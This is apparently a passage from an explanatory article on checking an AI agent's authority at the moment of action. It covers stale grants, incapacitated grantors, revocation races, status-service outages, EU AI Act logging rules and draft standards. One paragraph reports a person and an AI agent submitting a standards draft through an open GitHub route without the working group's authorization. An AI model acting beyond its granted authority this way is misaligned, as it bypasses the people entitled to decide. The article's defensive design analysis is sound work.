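A complete log may show that the agent relied on a genuine grant of authority that should no longer have counted. Bucci and colleagues argue that systems must check authority when an agent uses it, not only when somebody grants it or the agent logs in. They compare the problem to a familiar software bug in which a program checks something, then uses it after it has changed.

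An agent's authorization can remain valid after its task is no longer needed. Suppose the treasurer authorizes an agent to buy 40 laptops, and a colleague buys them the next day from another budget. The agent's credential is still valid and the order is within the authorized limits, so it buys 40 more. Bucci and colleagues call this *ghost execution*. Renewing the credential overnight would make matters worse, because renewal confirms that the agent may still log in, not that anyone still wants laptops. The researchers therefore want systems to track whether a task is still active separately from whether a credential is still valid.

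A grant can also outlast its maker's time in office, as when the council dismisses the treasurer who made it. In that case somebody knows about the dismissal and can send a revocation.

The hardest case is a treasurer who falls seriously ill. She still holds office and hasn't withdrawn the agent's authority, but she is no longer able to. The agent's software treats her silence as continued approval. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems track whether the person who granted authority can still direct or stop the agent. They distinguish five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If the treasurer were impaired, the agent could do only what she had authorized in advance for that situation, and would hold any new instructions. If she were unresponsive, authority would pass to somebody she had named beforehand, much as under a power of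 attorney.

Software would infer the state from signs such as her presence, responsiveness and usual behaviour. This seems the weakest part of the proposal, because a system that misreads a holiday or a bad week could take away a healthy person's powers. Bucci and colleagues also leave open who should have the authority to decide. A city can solve this more easily by appointing a deputy and writing down when the deputy takes over. A private person whose agent pays the household bills may have no such arrangement.

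Bucci and colleagues also describe a case from standards work. A person and an AI agent wrote a draft about this gap and submitted it through an open GitHub route without the responsible working group's authorization. The submission was discovered through an automated Slack notification. The records correctly listed a valid contributor, but there had been no check on whether the group wanted the submission.

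### A revocation that arrives one second late

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give a compact rule for authority at a particular moment. An agent has authority at time t only if

somebody delegated it ∧ t is within the permitted period ∧ nobody has revoked it by t

The difficulty is the last condition. A gateway can't know whether somebody revoked the grant a moment ago. It knows only the latest answer it received. Suppose a *status service* keeps track of revocations and the following happens:

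| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The council dismisses the treasurer and revokes her grants |
| 14:00:01 | The gateway asks the status service, which answers "in force" |
| 14:00:02 | The revocation reaches the status service |
| 14:00:03 | The bank pays the supplier |

The bank paid three seconds after the treasurer lost her authority, even though every component worked as designed. Bucci and colleagues call this race unavoidable. The council's decision and the gateway's query are concurrent in Lamport's sense, because neither could have influenced the other.

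The size of the gap depends on three delays. Let p be the time a revocation takes to reach the status service, c the time for which the gateway reuses an answer, and x the time between the gateway's last check and the payment. A payment can then go through up to

p + c + x

after the revocation. If p and x are two seconds each and the gateway asks every time, so that c = 0, the gap is at most four seconds. If it reuses answers for a minute, the gap grows to 64 seconds. An agent that makes one payment a second could make about 64 payments in that time, so a limit on the total also limits the damage.

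Better engineering can shorten these delays but can't remove them. But it can settle which event came first if revocations and payments go through one ledger, as in CapLease. The city could then adopt the rule that a dismissal takes effect when the ledger records it. This is harder if the council, the gateway and the bank keep separate systems whose operators don't want to wait for one another.

In Faramesh, revoking a permit also stops only future attempts to use it and doesn't invalidate a completed action, so the city would have to ask the supplier to refund the payment. The signed answer from 14:00:01 would then show that the agent's operator had checked and hadn't caused the delay.

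Expiry times are simpler because a recipient can check them without contacting anyone. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a signed mandate with a start time, an end time, an address for checking revocations and a flag for single use. In its example, the mandate lasts from 10:00 to 18:00. If the council dismissed the mandate's maker at noon, a recipient that checked only the times could honour it for another six hours.

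### When the status service is down

Checking authority at every use makes each payment depend on the status service. If the gateway can't reach that service, it has to refuse the payment or proceed without an answer. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If each payment needs answers from two such services that fail independently, and the gateway refuses payments when either is down, payments stop for about 86 minutes a month.

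A city can usually pay an invoice an hour late, but a hospital whose agent releases emergency supplies may not be able to wait. Bucci and colleagues would refuse by default when the status service is unavailable, but accept exceptions for emergency access and safety-critical systems if somebody has designed and justified them in advance. Such exceptions give an attacker with a revoked grant a reason to take the status service offline. Refusing by default gives the same reason to an attacker who only wants to stop the city's payments.

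Constant checks can also tire approvers, but many checks don't need a person. A system can check the staff register as often as needed to confirm that the treasurer still holds office, without interrupting her. Only she can say whether she still wants the laptops, so the city would do better to ask her only about large or unusual purchases.

### Legal duties from 2027 and standards still in draft

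The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime so that others can trace what happened. Providers must keep these logs and make them available to authorities. Surapani and colleagues cite Articles 12 and 19 for these duties and point out that writers on agent security often confuse Article 12 with the transparency rules in Article 13.

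The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Many agents will fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk areas include employment, education and essential public services, but it exempts systems that only carry out narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence a decision. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. An agent that pays approved invoices therefore seems less likely to qualify as high-risk than one that helps decide who receives a benefit. Surapani and colleagues add that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability,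 but no particular design. A hash chain or a signed delegation may help a provider comply, but neither is mandatory.

A cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. Surapani and colleagues report that the paper lists non-repudiation and audit-trail integrity as gaps and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. NIST also discussed agents in spring 2026, in working sessions for a planned cybersecurity profile for AI. Bucci and colleagues say NIST's guidance on agents is still moving from concept papers towards practical designs.

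OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), already lets a service record which program is acting on whose behalf, but it doesn't determine whether the delegation should continue. Dick Hardt's AAuth, an Internet-Draft, adds a record of the agent's "mission", but according to Bucci and colleagues, it doesn't yet let each agent pass on a narrower permission than it received.

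Kroehl's proposal is also only an Internet-Draft, an independent submission intended to inform rather than to become a standard. It expires on 10 March 2027 unless somebody updates or replaces it. Its mandates can contain grants that cover a type of action, with limits on details such as the recipient and amount. An audit record that cited such a grant would show that the treasurer allowed payments of this kind, but it would also need her signature on the exact details to show that she approved this particular payment. Bucci and colleagues ask standards bodies to specify what software must check at the moment of action, but their own text is an editor's draft.
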